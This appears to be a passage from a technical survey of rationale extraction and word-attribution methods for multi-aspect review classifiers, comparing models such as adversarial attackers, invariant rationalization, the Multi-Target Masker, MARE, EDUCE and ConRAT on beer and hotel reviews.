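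To show how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on smell reviews with only the penalties on length and breaks, so it selected a random 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor scored about 58% on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned accidental patterns.

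The 58% may underestimate the information in the fragments, because the full-text predictor was not trained on such fragments. In Yu and colleagues' table, a predictor trained and tested on a random 10% of the words was right 65.7% of the time, though for appearance and with a different network. A few random words thus contain some information about the rating, but far too little to explain 95% accuracy. Liu and colleagues also report that their predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor had largely overfitted. Their result shows that a predictor can learn from noise, but not that the generator and predictor usually develop a code that works on new reviews.

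They next test for such codes directly by training another network, the attacker, to select words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise for the smell, the attacker will find much less to select in a review that is negative about the smell. The attacker had a very high success rate against the standard model on all three beer aspects.

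The remedy also uses the attacker. While the generator and predictor train as usual, the predictor also learns to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker selects. This removes the full stop's value as a signal, so selecting it no longer helps the generator. After this training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about the same as guessing.

One worry is that the attacker will select real evidence, since a negative review may contain praise for the smell. Liu and colleagues calculate that if such phrases are equally common in negative and positive reviews, the predictor will still treat them as positive. Its confidence in "positive" settles at 0.75, because half the training examples push it toward 1 and the other half toward 0.5.

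Liu and colleagues also suggest that the attacker could help separate the aspects. If a review praises a beer's look and complains about its taste, the attacker would select the complaint to make an appearance model give the wrong answer, and the predictor would learn to treat that complaint as neutral. This would directly reduce cross-aspect reliance, but it requires reviews in which the aspects disagree, since a review that praises everything contains no complaint to select. They offer the idea as an intuition and, like the earlier researchers, use the decorrelated beer reviews.

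F1, which combines precision and recall, measures the quality of the rationales. The table also shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model from 2024, which was prompted to output a label and the words supporting it.

| Rationale F1 (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, about 10% of words | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| With attacker, about 10% | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
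| Standard model, about 20% | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| With attacker, about 20% | 76.2 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| Standard model, about 30% | 65.7 | 52.0 | 41.5 |
| With attacker, about 30% | 73.3 | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two examples in the prompt | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 |

The attacker improved all nine scores by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Each text result comes from a single random seed, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The scores are comparable only between models that select similar amounts of text. For appearance, where 18.5% of the words are annotated, a model that selects 10% of the words can reach an F1 of at most about 70%.

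The standard model's precision for appearance was 69.3% when it selected 10% of the words, far below the 96.3% that Lei and colleagues reported. This is probably in part because Lei and colleagues predicted the exact rating, whereas Liu and colleagues used only positive and negative labels. When Yu and colleagues tested the original design, precision was 90.1% with exact ratings and 86.1% with two labels. The change in task therefore accounts for only part of the difference, and the networks and training settings also differ.

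On hotel reviews, the standard model predicted cleanliness with 96.0% accuracy, but people had marked only 29.1% of the words it selected as evidence. Random selection would give a precision of about 9%. For location, accuracy was 97.5% and precision was 46.2%. The attacker raised precision to 34.7% for cleanliness and 50.2% for location. The models were almost always right, but about two thirds of the words they selected for cleanliness and half of those for location were still not marked as evidence.

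Fine-tuning Llama on the labels gave scores similar to those of the much smaller models. On the hotel reviews, its best results were slightly better than theirs for service and cleanliness and worse for location. With only two examples in the prompt, its precision on the beer reviews was between 13% and 18%, about what random selection would give. In one failure that Liu and colleagues print, Llama was asked about a beer's appearance but described the overall tone of the review as positive and quoted phrases about the balance of styles, the aftertaste and the beer as a whole. The Llama model was still small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what current language models can do. Llama also reads the whole review before giving its label, so even a perfect quotation wouldn't show that the label depended on the quoted words.

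### Incomplete rationales and larger networks

The usual training objective also rewards the generator little for finding all the evidence. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example of a review that says "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Either phrase is enough to predict a positive rating, so once the generator has found one, adding the other gains it almost nothing. The researchers also varied how much of the true rationale they included in the input to a trained predictor for beer smell. Once the input contained most of the rationale, adding the rest hardly reduced the prediction loss.

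They instead select the words that produce the longest internal vector in the predictor's network. A trained network tends to respond strongly to the kinds of input it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones, so the vector's length indicates how much of the input the network can use. They report that this produces better rationales than the usual objective on four text datasets. But a long vector doesn't show which aspect the words are about. If a smell model has learned to use praise for the taste, that praise should produce a long vector too.

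A stronger network can select worse words, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found on the smell reviews in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. The standard model's rationale F1 was 41.8% with a small one-layer recurrent network and 44.9% with three layers, but only 32.0% with BERT, a much larger network pretrained on general text. Three newer versions of the design also did worse with BERT than with either recurrent network.

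They attribute this to the way BERT processes text. In each layer, every word's vector takes in information from the other words, and by the last layer the vectors within a review are very similar. This makes it hard for the generator to distinguish a word about smell from a comma. To address this, they use BERT's earlier layers as the generator and its later layers as the predictor, discard irrelevant words along the way, and use the full text to guide the predictor during training. This raised F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods that used pretrained models.

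Yuan and colleagues also counted how often the BERT model predicted correctly when its rationale showed no clear reason for the prediction. They included a correct prediction if the rationale covered at most 20% of the annotated words and at least 30% of the selected words were punctuation, articles, prepositions and the like. These criteria fit 47.7% of the test reviews. The 30% threshold is generous, since many ordinary English phrases would meet it. With a 50% threshold, the figure was 12.4%.

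A small network can also select meaningful words about the wrong thing. Dai and Goebel worked with film reviews and images rather than beer reviews. In one of their examples, a small BERT model selected negative remarks about a television adaptation and misclassified the reviewer's opinion of the film. It classified the review correctly after they trained it to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger BERT model.

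Yuan and colleagues' most relevant experiment for multi-aspect classifiers tested transfer between aspects rather than word selection. They trained a classifier on appearance and used it, without further training, to predict smell and palate. A recurrent network did this well, and a BERT classifier with the same F1 for appearance did even better. They found the same pattern when they started from smell or palate. Part of the reason may be that reviewers use words like "nice" and "poor" for every aspect, so a classifier that had learned only to interpret sentences about appearance could still recognize praise for the smell. But the transfer also means that much of what the network learned from the appearance ratings was not specific to appearance.

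## Selecting words when the ratings stay correlated

The precise rationales described so far came from models trained on reviews in which the aspect ratings disagree. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained on reviews in which the ratings agree.

They used the same kind of regression as Lei and colleagues, without the overall score, but took their training reviews from the half with the smallest prediction errors and used the other half for validation. Each aspect had 10,000 training reviews, split evenly between positive and negative ratings. Every model had to choose one run of 10, 20 or 30 consecutive words, because the older models did much worse still when they could choose words freely.

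### How far the standard model falls

| Rationale precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words annotated (random selection) | 18.5 | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| Standard model, 10 words | 13.5 | 30.3 | 28.2 |
| With complement predictor, 10 words | 15.8 | 48.9 | 14.2 |
| Invariant model, 10 words | 49.5 | 48.2 | 32.8 |
| Standard model, 20 words | 13.5 | 34.3 | 19.8 |
| With complement predictor, 20 words | 15.6 | 35.7 | 20.7 |
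| Invariant model, 20 words | 58.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Standard model, 30 words | 26.3 | 40.0 | 19.2 |
| With complement predictor, 30 words | 12.6 | 33.0 | 22.0 |
| Invariant model, 30 words | 54.0 | 44.7 | 26.5 |

For appearance, the standard model's shorter selections were less precise than random ones. Adding the complement predictor, which penalizes the generator for leaving useful evidence unselected, did not reliably fix this. In 30-word selections, it cut the precision for appearance by more than half. This could happen if comments on other aspects count as useful evidence.

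The problem was hard to detect from accuracy alone. With 20 words selected, the standard model predicted appearance correctly in 77.7% of the validation reviews. Chang and colleagues' invariant model reached 81.3%, but its precision was more than four times as high.

Correlation probably doesn't explain the whole drop from Lei and colleagues' 96.3% for appearance, because Chang and colleagues also used far fewer reviews, two labels instead of exact ratings, and a single run of words.

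In a cleaner comparison, Antognini and colleagues trained the standard model once on the decorrelated beer reviews and once on the full collection, then listed the words most characteristic of each aspect's rationales. On the decorrelated reviews, the list for appearance begins with "head", "color", "white" and "brown". On the full collection, it begins with "nothing", "beautiful", "lager" and "nice", and it also includes "macro" and "corn", which suggest a cheap beer rather than describe its appearance. The list for smell changes from "sweet", "malt" and "hops" to "faint", "nice" and "mild". So with correlated ratings, the model relied more on general tone and on the type of beer.

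### Words with a stable link to the rating

The invariant model assumes that comments about smell predict the smell rating equally well in every group of reviews, while other comments predict it better in some groups than in others. Chang and colleagues suggest grouping reviews by brand, for example, because some brands look better and others feel better in the mouth.

They illustrate this with three yes-or-no variables. The smell comment determines the smell rating with 90% reliability, and the rating determines the reviewer's closing verdict with 90% reliability. The palate comment agrees with the smell comment and the verdict when those two agree, and is a coin flip otherwise. If half of the smell comments are positive, all three variables predict the smell rating with exactly 90% accuracy, so training for accuracy does not favor the smell comment.

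In a second group of reviews, 60% of the smell comments are positive. A positive smell comment still means a positive rating 90% of the time, but the figure rises to 92.6% for a positive verdict and 91.2% for a positive palate comment. These small increases are enough to identify the smell comment as the stable one.

To exploit such differences, Chang and colleagues use a generator and two predictors. Both predictors receive the selected words, but only one of them is told which group the review belongs to. The generator minimizes

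L_i + λ · h(L_i − L_e)

where L_i is the loss of the predictor without the group label, L_e is the loss of the predictor with it, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and h is an increasing function. If knowing the group improves the prediction, the selected words have a different link to the rating in different groups, and the generator pays for the gap.

Chang and colleagues first tested this on film reviews to which they had added commas and full stops that matched the sentiment in 90% of one training group and 70% of the other. They mostly reversed this link in the test reviews. The standard model selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews and was right 72.3% of the time. The invariant model never selected it and was right 87.1% of the time.

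For beer, they formed the two training groups from the quarter of reviews with the smallest regression errors and the quarter with the next smallest. To estimate how much precision this recovers, we can compare results at the share of words that Lei and colleagues' model selected, about 20 words for appearance and 10 for smell and palate. The invariant model closes about half of the gap between the standard model's precision on agreeing reviews and Lei and colleagues' figures for appearance, about a quarter for smell, and less than a tenth for palate. These fractions are rough because the experiments differ in other ways.

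The gains also depend on the set-up. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) compared the same models on 60,000 beer reviews, sampled without decorrelating the aspect ratings. When the models selected 20 words, the invariant model was more precise than the standard one for every aspect, including taste (46.6% against 28.1%). With 10 words, it was well ahead for appearance but slightly behind for smell (31.3% against 33.3%) and clearly behind for palate (16.4% against 25.1%). In the examples they examined, the older models often swapped the passages for smell, palate and taste, much like the invented shifted classifier, or picked the same passage for several aspects.

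### Words that leave nothing to add

In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that the invariant approach requires knowing the misleading features in advance, because someone has to divide the reviews into groups in which those features behave differently. Their own method doesn't require dividing the reviews into groups.

They too start from an invented example. A beer is equally likely to come from a reputable brand or not. The comments on its smell and taste each match the brand's reputation 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time. If a review praises the taste, the probability that it also praises the smell is

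0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the probability of a positive smell rating is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

So the taste comment predicts the smell rating fairly well. But once we know what the review says about smell, the taste comment adds no information about the rating. The probability of a positive rating is 0.9 if the review praises the smell, whatever it says about taste. In causal graph terms, the smell comment d-separates the taste comment from the smell rating.

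The example can also show why the groups in the beer experiment were imperfect. Suppose that the taste rating matches the taste comment 90% of the time. Among reviews whose two ratings agree, the smell rating is positive 96.5% of the time when the review praises the smell, and also 96.5% of the time when it praises the taste. Across all reviews, the figures are 90% and 75.6%. The link between the taste comment and the smell rating changes more, so a penalty on instability favors the smell comment. But the smell comment's link to the smell rating also changes, because the groups were defined partly by that rating.

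Liu and colleagues train the generator to select words so that the rest of the review adds no information about the rating beyond what those words reveal. They measure any remaining dependence with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Yu and colleagues' complement predictor discourages leftover words that predict the rating, but this method allows them if they only repeat information in the selected words. A smell model can therefore leave out the taste comment in the example without a penalty.

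If the selected words d-separate the rest of the review from the rating, the selection provably includes every direct cause of the rating. It can also include words that aren't direct causes. Selecting the whole review would satisfy the condition, so a separate penalty has to keep the selection short.

A more serious problem is the assumption that people assign the smell rating by reading the smell comment. BeerAdvocate's ratings come from reviewers who smelled and tasted the beer, and the comment is only a partial record of their opinion. In the earlier two-signal model, the taste signal improved the smell prediction even when the smell signal was available. In that case, the smell comment doesn't d-separate the taste comment from the smell rating, and a generator that follows the criterion strictly would have to select both comments. A halo effect in the ratings would have the same consequence.

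Liu and colleagues report F1 scores up to 13.7% higher than earlier methods. This is their largest gain across several datasets, so it doesn't show how much the criterion typically helps on correlated beer reviews.

Researchers have continued to question whether rationales should simply be the words that best predict the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) builds on the d-separation result and aims to ensure that the generator gains no more from selecting non-causal features than from selecting noise. The 2025 method that selects words by the length of the predictor's internal vector belongs to the same line of work.

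But several tests of these ideas avoid the hardest case, in which a comment about one aspect, such as taste, contains real information about the rating for another, such as smell. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) added misleading punctuation to beer reviews, and two earlier rationale models always selected it. The paper's causal method did better on most measures, though it had more trouble avoiding the punctuation for smell than for palate. The added punctuation, however, had no connection to the beer's qualities. Liu and colleagues' 2025 work on attackers used the decorrelated reviews to study only the correlations that the selection process adds.

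### Making the aspects compete for words

All of these methods train a separate model for each aspect, so nothing prevents the smell and taste models from selecting the same sentence. Antognini and colleagues' Multi-Target Masker handles all the aspects together. For each word, it outputs a probability for every aspect and one for "irrelevant". These probabilities sum to 1, so a word with a probability of 0.8 for taste can have at most 0.2 for smell.

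The masker then makes one copy of the review per aspect, multiplying each word's vector by its probability for that aspect. A shared network encodes every copy, and a separate classifier for each aspect predicts its rating. One penalty pushes the share of words assigned to any aspect toward a target, 15% for beer and 10% for hotels, and the other discourages changes of aspect between neighboring words. As each aspect's rationale, Antognini and colleagues take the words for which that aspect has the highest probability.

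The masker was trained on the full collections, in which the ratings are correlated. The table compares it with models that have a separate encoder and attention mechanism for each aspect and learn all the ratings together. Sparse attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero.

| Model | Precision, appearance (%) | Precision, smell (%) | Precision, palate (%) | F1, beer | F1, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
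| Shared encoder, separate outputs | n/a | n/a | n/a | 76.5 | 90.3 |
| Separate attention per aspect | 44.9 | 51.3 | 32.9 | 78.5 | 90.2 |
| Separate sparse attention per aspect | 74.5 | 87.0 | 42.8 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| Standard rationale model, one per aspect | 96.3* | 95.1* | 80.2* | 76.6 | 87.5 |
| Multi-Target Masker | 96.7 | 96.6 | 81.7 | 78.6 | 89.9 |
| Shared encoder with the masks as extra input | n/a | n/a | n/a | 78.9 | 90.8 |

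*Trained on decorrelated reviews. The F1 scores are for models trained on the full collections.

The masker's F1 ranged from 74.9 to 82.0 across the four beer aspects. For hotels, it ranged from 92.8 to 93.9 on four aspects but was only 76.3 on the fifth.

This is the best evidence so far that correlated ratings don't prevent a network from finding the right sentences. The masker trained on the full collection was as precise as the standard model trained on reviews chosen to make the task easier. One reason may be that the full collection still contains reviews in which the aspects disagree. The masker's training set of roughly 1.27 million reviews would include most of those in Lei and colleagues' decorrelated subsets. By contrast, Chang and colleagues' models were trained on 10,000 reviews from the half where the aspects agree most. But a large collection isn't enough by itself, because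 the standard model also did much worse when Antognini and colleagues trained it on the original data.

Part of the separation comes from the method itself, which assigns each word in a rationale to its most probable aspect. Barring ties, the smell and taste rationales can't share a word even if the network has learned nothing about beer, so the lack of overlap isn't evidence of learning.

The competition doesn't explain the precision. A masker could satisfy it by assigning the smell sentence to taste and the taste sentence to smell. Four groups of words can be matched with four ratings in 24 ways, and because the design treats all the aspects alike, only the ratings can show which match is right. The competition doesn't explain the F1 scores either. On beer, separate attention scored almost the same as the masker with less than half its precision for appearance, and on hotels the plain shared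 encoder scored slightly higher than the masker.

Caution is also needed because the masks are soft. A word in the taste rationale can still enter the smell classifier at reduced strength, and highlighting only the most probable aspect hides this. The masks also show some mixing on the full collection, where the list of characteristic words for smell begins with "taste" and the list for appearance includes "smell" and "aroma". This is perhaps because the mask for one aspect often runs on into the start of the next passage. On the decorrelated reviews, the list for smell begins with "smell", "aroma" and "nose".

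When Antognini and colleagues added the masks to a shared encoder's input, its F1 on beer reviews rose from 76.5 to 78.9. But that classifier reads the full review again, so even with the words about smell marked, it can still use the others to predict the smell rating.

### Letting a word serve several aspects

A word such as "room" can be relevant to several aspects, so forcing each word to belong mainly to one is awkward. *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives each aspect its own mask, so a word can be selected for several aspects or none. It places one special token per aspect in front of the review. In a pretrained language model, each special token gathers information from the words that its aspect's mask keeps.

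A transformer normally lets every word take in information from every other word. MARE allows this only between words that share at least one aspect. If "good place" belongs to location and "bad service" to service, words can interact within each phrase but not across the two. This method, which Jiang and colleagues call hard deletion, also replaces the vectors of deleted words with zeros. In an earlier method, deleted words no longer affected the remaining ones but still took in information from them, so the aspects could not be fully isolated.

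Information can still leak between aspects. If "hotel" belongs to both, it can take in information from "bad service" in one layer and pass it to "good place" in the next. The deletion also starts only after a certain layer, when each word's vector already reflects the words around it. A selected smell word can therefore carry some information about taste, even though the taste words are gone.

MARE's rationales match the annotations very well, but the beer results come from the decorrelated reviews. When MARE selected about the same share of words as the annotators, its precision was 95.4% for appearance, 93.9% for smell and 82.2% for palate. Its average rationale F1 was 88.8%, compared with 65.6% for the standard model.

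YOFO, an earlier model that also deletes words between the layers of a pretrained network, reached 86.5% while handling one aspect at a time, so most of that gain doesn't come from handling the aspects together. Jiang and colleagues report that learning the aspects in turn rather than all at once takes 17.9% less memory and 25.2% less training time. Each batch of reviews then trains only one aspect's mask, so every aspect can keep its own decorrelated subset. How well MARE would separate the aspects with ordinary ratings is still unknown.

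### Penalizing concepts that resemble each other

The masker and MARE use the aspects as fixed categories. Another approach is to let the network learn its own categories and then check whether they resemble the aspects.

For each of ten unnamed concepts, the network in *EDUCE* selects an excerpt of 3 to 10 words and decides whether the concept is present. The final prediction depends only on these ten yes-or-no decisions. Another classifier predicts which concept an excerpt came from, and training penalizes the network when this classifier is wrong. The penalty pushes the excerpts for each concept to resemble one another and to differ from those for other concepts.

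The researchers trained the network on about 260,000 beer reviews to predict four aspects and the overall score together. The reviews were in separate sets for the different aspects, and their total is close to that of Lei and colleagues' three subsets, so the ratings were probably less correlated than in the full collection. The table shows the precision of nine concepts in the best training run.

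| Concept | Appearance (%) | Smell (%) | Palate (%) | Taste (%) | Example excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | "good head and lacing" |
| 3 | 1.5 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 | "rich malt scents" |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 15.0 | "creamy mouthfeel that" |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 10.5 | "mouthfeel is wonderful" |
| 0 | 0.9 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 40.6 | "coffee and chocolate flavors" |
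| 4 | 45.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | "12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade" |
| 5 | 7.3 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 28.9 | "it is delicious" |
| 6 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 28.7 | "a damn good" |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 5.9 | "easy to drink" |

Concept 1, which the table leaves out, also consists of general praise, such as "enjoyed this beer". So the network found clear matches for appearance and smell, and two for palate, but none for taste. The concept closest to taste was more often about smell. Several other concepts captured tone or packaging.

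Even a clean concept doesn't guarantee distinct evidence for a rating. Each of the five predicted ratings can draw on all ten answers, so the smell rating could depend on concept 7, which is almost entirely about appearance. Checking this would require the weights that connect the concepts to each rating. The ten answers also lost information. Predictions based on them had a mean squared error of 0.0119, about a third higher than the 0.0089 of a network that read the full review.

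The researchers also trained the network without the penalty on encyclopedia entries and news articles, then measured how often a newly trained classifier could identify the concept behind an excerpt. Removing the penalty lowered this classifier's accuracy from 82.4% to 25.9% on the encyclopedia entries and from 78% to 31% on the news. The network's own accuracy rose slightly, from 97.0% to 97.4% on the entries and from 87.5% to 88.2% on the news. A large effect is unsurprising because the penalty rewards almost exactly what this test measures. Still, training for the labels alone produced much less distinct concepts.

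Antognini and Faltings trained their model, ConRAT, on the overall beer rating alone. It selects ten passages of equal length, identifies which are relevant, and adds up their contributions to the prediction. Separate penalties discourage passages that overlap and passages with similar internal vectors. The model also learns to match the predictions of a "teacher" network that takes the whole review as input. After training, the researchers kept the five concepts that overlapped least and matched them to the aspects by hand.

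With 20-word passages, ConRAT's average rationale F1 was 44.9%, compared with 34.8% for the invariant model and 24.9% for the standard one, even though those two models had ratings for each aspect. ConRAT's advantage over the invariant model shrank with 10 words (28.0% against 25.5%) and disappeared with five (17.5% against 18.1%). The average includes the "overall" aspect, which was ConRAT's best result and the only aspect for which it had ratings. With 20 words, only 31.9% of the words ConRAT selected for smell and 29.0% of those it selected for palate were in the relevant sentences.

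The overall rating can't have taught the network to tell smell from taste. Much of the separation probably came from the penalties together with the format of the reviews. Many reviewers discuss appearance, smell, taste and palate in that order, often under headings such as "a:" and "s:". A network that has to pick several different passages will tend to land in different parts of the review. The ablations, with five concepts and 10-word passages, fit this explanation:

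| ConRAT | Accuracy (%) | Average precision (%) | Average rationale F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.6 | 47.6 | 26.9 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 91.1 | 31.5 | 18.4 |
| Without the similarity penalty | 90.9 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| All concepts treated as present | 89.7 | 43.1 | 21.4 |
| Without the teacher | 86.5 | 45.3 | 27.0 |

Removing either penalty made the rationales much worse and the predictions slightly more accurate. Antognini and Faltings attribute the gain in accuracy to misleading correlations, though the penalties may also prevent the network from choosing the most informative passages.

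ConRAT also predicted the sentiment of the four aspects whose ratings it wasn't trained on, with accuracies between 91.8% and 94.4% for five-word passages. A review with a good overall score usually has good scores for everything else, which makes these accuracies less impressive.

### Ratings, architecture or penalties

These models separate the aspects for different reasons. The last column lists the closest available comparisons to removing one part of each method, but only the EDUCE and ConRAT comparisons are true ablations.

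| Model | Ratings and reviews used for beer | Separation built into the design | Added pressure to separate | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Target Masker | Four aspects, full collection | Aspects compete for each word | Penalty for switching aspect between neighboring words | With separate attention, appearance precision is 44.9% instead of 96.7% |
| MARE | Three aspects, decorrelated | One mask per aspect, with sharing allowed | None between aspects | With one aspect at a time (YOFO), rationale F1 is 86.5% instead of 88.8% |
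| EDUCE | Four aspects and overall, probably decorrelated | One excerpt per concept, with sharing allowed | Excerpts must reveal their concept | Without the penalty, 25.9% of excerpts are identifiable instead of 82.4% (encyclopedia entries) |
| ConRAT | Overall only, correlated | One passage per concept | Penalties for overlap and similarity | Without the similarity penalty, rationale F1 is 17.0% instead of 26.9% |

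Penalties matter for EDUCE and ConRAT, but they only make the concepts distinct. They can't determine which concept belongs to which aspect, and in ConRAT people did that matching. In the Multi-Target Masker, the architecture keeps the rationales separate and the ratings link each one to its aspect. The comparison with separate attention suggests that the ratings alone would have produced much less precise selections, although the two designs differ in more than whether aspects compete for words. MARE adds little evidence here, because its reviews were already decorrelated and a single-aspect model did almost as well.

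Training the masker with the overall rating copied into every aspect's place could isolate the contribution of the aspect ratings. ConRAT's results suggest that the masks might still divide a review roughly along its sections. But nothing would tie a particular mask to smell rather than taste, so any precision that depended on matching masks to the correct aspects should disappear.

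## Erasing and scoring words in a trained classifier

An ordinary multi-aspect classifier has no generator or mask to show which words it uses for each rating. To find out, researchers either erase parts of the text and measure how the prediction changes, or calculate a score for each word from the network's internal values. Neither method changes the trained classifier's weights.

### Erasing one word at a time

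Li and colleagues measure a word's importance by how much the classifier's loss on the correct label grows without it. Let S = −log P(correct label) be the loss on the full text, and S₋w the loss after erasing word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = (S₋w − S) / S

averaged over the test texts that contain the word. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables follow this version, in which helpful words have positive scores. The same formula works for a hidden unit or a single number in a word's vector, which Li and colleagues erase by setting it to 0.

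Dividing by S makes the score depend heavily on the classifier's initial confidence. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 60%, the score is about 50. A drop of the same size, from 60% to 21%, gives a score of about 2. In film-review sentences, "masterpiece" scored 104 with a Bi-LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) but only 3.3 with a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bi-LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words, but part of the gap may just reflect greater initial confidence.

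Some words have negative scores, which means the classifier does better without them. One example is "revelatory" in a negative review that calls a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". In a multi-aspect classifier, a taste word with a negative score for smell would suggest the smell output uses the taste sentence and gets the smell rating wrong because of it.

### The fewest words that change a rating

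Opinions often take several words, so Li and colleagues also look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so they train a second network, the policy, to decide for each word whether to erase it. The policy learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out erasures, and those that earn a high reward become more probable. The reward for erasing a set of words D is

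R = (1/|D|) · 1[label changes] − γ Σ_s Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

Here |D| is the number of erased words, and the bracketed term is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't. z_t is 1 for an erased word and 0 for any other, and the sums run over the sentences s and the words t in each. The second part subtracts γ each time an erasure starts or stops within a sentence. Rationale models use a similar penalty. If erasing four neighboring words in the middle of a sentence changes the label, the reward is 0.25 − 2γ.

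This resembles how Lei and colleagues train their generator, but here the classifier stays fixed. Because the classifier can't adapt to the policy's choices, the two networks can't develop the kind of code that undermines some rationale models.

Li and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers on their less correlated subsets of hotel reviews. One was a Bi-LSTM and the other a memory network that weights both words and sentences by attention. The policy mostly erased phrases about the aspect being rated. With the Bi-LSTM, however, it had to erase more words to change the rating, and it sometimes erased passages about other aspects or the overall impression. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

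The evidence is a table of four reviews with the erased words in color. There is no count of how many erased words concerned the right aspect, so we can't compare the result with the rationale precision of other models. The classifiers also weren't very accurate. The Bi-LSTM, the recurrent network mentioned earlier, got fewer than a third of the room ratings right. With the same five possible ratings, the memory network's accuracy ranged from 38.0% for value to 54.0% for location.

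The stray erasures also have more than one possible cause. The Bi-LSTM may have used words about other aspects. Or the policy may have failed to identify the right words, because it chooses them using the classifier's internal vectors, which may mix information from neighboring sentences. Li and colleagues also don't mention a shared encoder, and each aspect had its own set of reviews, so they were probably testing a separate classifier for each of the four aspects, not one classifier with four outputs.

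### Scores from gradients and attention

Erasing words requires a new prediction for every word or group of words. Gradients provide a score for all the words at once. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, score each word by the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input that marks the word's presence. For aspect k and a word with vector e_t, this works out as

g_{k,t} = |e_t · ∂ŷ_k/∂e_t|

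The score estimates how fast the predicted rating changes when the word's vector starts to shrink. In the shared-encoder design, where ŷ_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k), it becomes

g_{k,t} = ŷ_k(1 − ŷ_k) · |w_k · (∂h/∂e_t) e_t|

The factor ŷ_k(1 − ŷ_k) is the same for every word in the review, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends on the aspect only through the weights w_k. If the smell and taste weights point in the same direction, the two outputs rank the words identically in every review.

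The factor does affect the size of the scores, which nearly vanish when the prediction is close to 0 or 1. Integrated gradients reduce this problem. As Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2022), in *Locally Distributed Activation Vectors for Guided Feature Attribution*, describe the method, it accumulates the gradients on a straight path from a baseline, in which all word vectors are zero, to the actual text. The score is

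IG_{k,t} = e_t · ∫₀¹ ∂ŷ_k(αe)/∂e_t dα

where ŷ_k(αe) is the prediction when α scales down every word vector. The scores for all the words add up to the difference between the prediction for the review and the prediction for the baseline.

Suppose that two words add 4 and 1 to the input of σ, and nothing else contributes. The prediction is 0.993, but the gradient scores are only 0.027 and 0.007. Integrated gradients give 0.395 and 0.099, which add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.993, apart from rounding.

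A classifier with attention computes a weight α_t for each position in the text, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the hidden states into one vector, h = Σ_t α_t h_t. If each aspect has its own attention mechanism, it also has its own list of word weights, with no further calculation needed. But the weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raises or lowers the rating. And α_t applies to the hidden state h_t, which also contains information about the surrounding words.

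### Comparing the rankings for different aspects

Any of these methods can rank the words of a review separately for each output. The next step is to compare the rankings. The table shows an example with invented scores from a classifier with three outputs, for the invented review "Clear amber body. Lovely pine aroma. Dull, watery flavour." Each score is a percentage of the total for its output.

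| Word | Look | Smell | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| amber | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| body | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| lovely | 14 | 30 | 12 |
| pine | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| aroma | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| dull | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| watery | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| flavour | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| **Share on the aspect's own sentence** | **64** | **57** | **71** |

The overlap between two selections is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses this ratio to compare a model's selection with words that people marked, but the ratio can also compare two aspects. The top three words are "lovely", "dull" and "pine" for smell, and "dull", "watery" and "lovely" for taste. They share two of four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5. Two random selections of three words from nine would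 have an average overlap of about 0.23. The selection for look has an overlap of only 0.2 with each of the others.

The share of the score on the right sentence measures whether each output relies on the sentence about its own aspect, which the overlap does not. A classifier that used the taste sentence for smell and the smell sentence for taste would have no overlap, but its shares would be close to zero. In the table, the smell output has 57% of its score on the smell sentence and 34% on the taste sentence. Each sentence contains a third of the words, so the taste sentence gets about as much as it would if the score were spread evenly.

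These percentages don't show whether a word raises or lowers a rating. With signed scores, we could also see whether "dull" lowers the smell rating, as it would if the classifier followed the general tone.

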